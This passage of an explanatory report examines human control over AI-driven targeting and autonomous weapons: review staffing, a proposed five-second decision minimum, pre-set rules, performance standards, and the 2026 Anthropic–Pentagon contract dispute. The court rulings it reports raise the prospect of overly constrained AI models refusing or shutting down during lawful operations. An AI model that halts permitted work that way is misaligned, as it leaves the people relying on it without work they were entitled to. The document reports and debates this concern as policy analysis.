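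The law's requirements show what people need to control an attack. To verify a target, a person needs current information about it, time to examine that information, and the competence to understand both the target and the software. To meet the duties to refrain from unlawful attacks and to cancel them, the person needs the authority to refuse an attack and the means to stop one. Accountability requires a record of who decided what and on what evidence, and somebody who will act on that record. Accountability also matters before an attack, because commanders who expect to be questioned later have more reason to give reviewers the time they need.

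People can lose control when only one of these conditions is missing, as happened in several of the cases described earlier.

| Condition | What a person needs | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Current evidence that does not come only from the recommendation | The target database still listed the school in Minab as a military building |
| Time | Long enough to examine the evidence | An Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets |
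| Competence | Knowledge of the target, the setting and the software's faults | A Patriot officer seems not to have realised that readying a launcher would make it fire |
| Authority to refuse | The power to say no without fear of punishment | Israeli officers said their superiors had approved Lavender's output and wanted more targets |
| Means to stop | A working link, or a limit that ends the attack by itself | A Hornet drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to turn away |
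| Accountability | A record of the decision, and someone who acts on it | The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab nine months after the strike |

### How many reviewers a day of strikes needs

Time is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. A force that attacks N targets in a day and spends t hours reviewing each one needs N × t ÷ 24 reviewers on duty at all times. On the first day in Iran, the pace was 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. At that pace, thirty-minute reviews would take 500 hours of work a day, which requires 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Five-minute reviews would require four reviewers on duty, and two-hour reviews would require 84.

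These figures assume that the work arrives evenly and that nobody takes a break. If half the targets came up in the first four hours, the force would need 63 reviewers on duty during those hours. If two people checked each target independently, all of these figures would double.

A large military has enough people to do this. Adding 21 reviewers would roughly double the 20-person targeting cell of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but the enlarged cell would still be about a fiftieth the size of the 2003 cell whose performance the original 20 people matched. Staff can also review fixed sites before a war starts. At 30 minutes each, 13 people could check 1,000 buildings in a 40-hour week, although finding new images or calling another agency would often take longer. For buildings that have stood in the same place for years, reviewers lack time mostly because of how commanders assign people and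 when they choose to attack.

A missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes leaves less time for review, but a launcher in the open is also much easier to identify than a building that may have changed its use, so it makes sense to vary the length of the review. The 30 minutes are an assumption, and an armed force would have to measure how long its own reviewers need. More time does not help if the information is wrong, as it was for the school in Minab.

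### A legal minimum for decision time

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement when necessary for a mission, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

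ARI's best argument is that autonomy is most dangerous in the conditions where armed forces most want it, when targets are numerous, decisions are urgent and the enemy has cut communications. Operators are then likely to defer to the machine or be unable to intervene. ARI cites Maven's early image models as an example of software failing in unfamiliar surroundings. They had trained on Middle Eastern footage and were of little use in Ukraine until developers added local satellite images. Enemies can also tamper with training data. ARI wants Congress to act soon because it is easier to design a requirement into a weapon than to add it once units depend on the weapon.

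A limit in seconds is also much easier to enforce than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since an inspector could check it in the software's logs. But five seconds is so short that one person could review all 1,000 of the first day's targets in Iran in 83 minutes. The Israeli officer's 20 seconds per target would be four times the minimum. If the rule covered only autonomous attacks, it would not apply to Lavender or Maven, because both leave the formal decision to a person.

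ARI's own evidence also suggests that five seconds may be too little. It says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies behind these figures tested how quickly drivers grasp a traffic scene when they take over from an automated car, and a road scene is far easier to understand than a building whose use may have changed. ARI also says that operators with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation. It calls its five-second limit a bare minimum rather than a guarantee of meaningful oversight, but a commander might well treat compliance as proof that oversight was adequate.

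The rule is hard to apply when jamming has cut the link, because nobody can use the five seconds. Either a person must choose the target before the link fails, as with terminal guidance, or the commander must issue a waiver. Frequent waivers would undermine the rule, though Congress would at least learn from the notices how often weapons attack without human approval.

Another ARI proposal, which might do more for human control, would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon signed a contract. This would make reviewers better informed and more competent, and they need to be both to make good use of any extra time.

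### Human choices built in beforehand

Others would move human judgment earlier and remove some approvals. Each approval takes time, and often the officer can only accept or reject one option that software has chosen. Before the weapon is launched, people can discuss which targets it may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions it must stop. They can consult lawyers and use recorded data to test these limits. The crews of Aegis warships work this way when they write rules for automatic fire, and Annett's idea of "human authority at machine speed" includes similar choices about a system's goals and thresholds. The law's reference to people who "plan" an attack also gives this approach some support.

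This approach does well on time and competence, and it can make accountability clearer. If an officer signs a rule limiting the weapon to one type of drone, over ten kilometres of sea, for two hours, an inquiry can examine that specific decision, whereas an officer who has approved 400 recommendations in a shift may not remember any of them.

The main weakness of rules set in advance is that the information behind them goes out of date. A rule that was sound on Monday may be dangerous by Thursday if refugees have started using the road. The law requires attackers to cancel an attack when a mistake becomes apparent, but nobody will notice the mistake if nobody is watching. Protection then depends on the limits already set, so they have to be tight and expire quickly. This can work well over a sea lane closed to civilian traffic, but conditions in a city may change too often for any rule to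 stay accurate for long.

The argument about delay applies only to urgent targets. Armed forces can set limits beforehand and still require approval when there is time. Screens can reduce the other problem by showing several options, including waiting, instead of one recommendation with a button.

### Performance as the standard

One can also argue that a weapon needs no human approval if it performs well enough. Civilians care much more about whether an attack hits them than about whether a person approved it. Suppose crews wrongly attack five in every 1,000 civilian vehicles they encounter, and an autonomous drone in the same conditions wrongly attacks one. If the crews had to make the decision, four more vehicles, and the people in them, would be wrongly attacked for every 1,000 encountered. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and the experiments on reviewers show that a person with less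 skill than the machine can make its results worse.

This argument is hard to reject if the figures are sound. Few people would want a crew to approve every shot at incoming missiles if that let more missiles through. But it is hard to get such figures for complicated tasks against an enemy who adapts, and to measure how serious the errors are as well as how many there are.

Performance standards work better for distinction than for proportionality. Testers can often establish whether an object was a missile or an airliner, and then count the software's errors. They have no comparable way to establish whether destroying a bridge was worth three civilian lives. Officers can compare the software's choices with those of experienced commanders, but commanders disagree with one another, and a match would not prove that the choice was right.

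Good performance does not replace accountability either. The people who approve and deploy an off-the-loop weapon can answer for that decision if they had strong evidence that the weapon worked in the conditions where they used it. If they lacked that evidence, the weapon's later success would not make the decision responsible. The argument therefore supports autonomous weapons where targets are distinctive, few civilians are present and testing is realistic, but gives much less support to an agent that weighs civilian lives across a whole campaign.

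### Judgment on the scene

A person near the target may notice something that nobody thought to include in a rule. In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls watching an Afghan village with other American soldiers in 2004. A girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with her goats, and they later realised she had been reporting their position to Taliban fighters by radio. Scharre believes the law of war might have allowed them to shoot her, since scouting for fighters can count as taking part in hostilities. None of the soldiers suggested it, but a machine that applied the law correctly might have killed her.

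The example shows that obeying the law is not always enough, and that a person can refuse to use force that the law permits. Recognising surrender is a related problem, because a frightened soldier may drop his rifle, raise one injured arm or crawl towards the enemy. Someone watching may understand a gesture that no programmer anticipated, and a person on the scene may also be able to wait, call out or move closer.

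But being there does not guarantee good judgment. Most of the Australian cadets in the remote-weapon experiment would apparently have shot a man holding a camera, and the commander on the ground during the Baghdadi raid called in the attack on men who said they were farm labourers. People near a threat are also in danger, so they have a reason to shoot early that a remote operator does not. The argument is also of little use for air and missile strikes, where the attacking side usually has nobody near the target.

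This argument is most persuasive when a target's legal status depends on behaviour, as it does for people who may be surrendering, wounded or only briefly involved in the fighting. A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, although attacking the crew once they surrender is unlawful. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots demands a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, and this distinction gives that demand some support. A remote operator with a clear live picture could supply some of the same judgment, but not once the drone has lost its link.

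### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep a limit on autonomous weapons through its contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 24 February Hegseth told the company to agree within three days. It refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

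Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about performance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models. Better models could remove this objection, but not his objection to mass surveillance, which rests largely on democratic values.

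The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the company might disable or change its model during a war. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a company creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of critical software. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon.

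The Pentagon is right that a company should not decide on individual attacks. A company that did would hold part of a commander's power from outside the chain of command, and a unit under fire could not wait for its approval. But a published limit on what a product can safely do is different from a veto over each operation. Aircraft makers state the loads their wings can carry without being seen as taking command. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

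Permission for "any lawful use" also does not settle whether the software is good enough for the job. Lawfulness depends partly on reliability, because an attacker may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians in the conditions at hand. A supplier's warning about failures is therefore relevant evidence, even if the government makes the final decision. It should not be the only evidence, because suppliers can be too cautious or too confident.

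Anthropic's restrictions were a weak means of control. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its terms through the software or shut down a model once it was in use, so the restrictions worked only if the Pentagon chose to obey them. In terms of the six conditions, the contract gave Anthropic neither the information to detect a forbidden attack nor the means to stop one.

The courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that, a day after the designation, Michael had told the company "we are very close here" in a message about a contract, which was hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another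 supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that this law defines risk more broadly, and the majority held that the definition does not require a bad motive. Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version, and the majority said the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations, a phrase quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

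On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

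Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, companies will have less reason to restrict uses they think their models are not ready for, and the Pentagon will depend more on its own testers to find out whether a model is ready.
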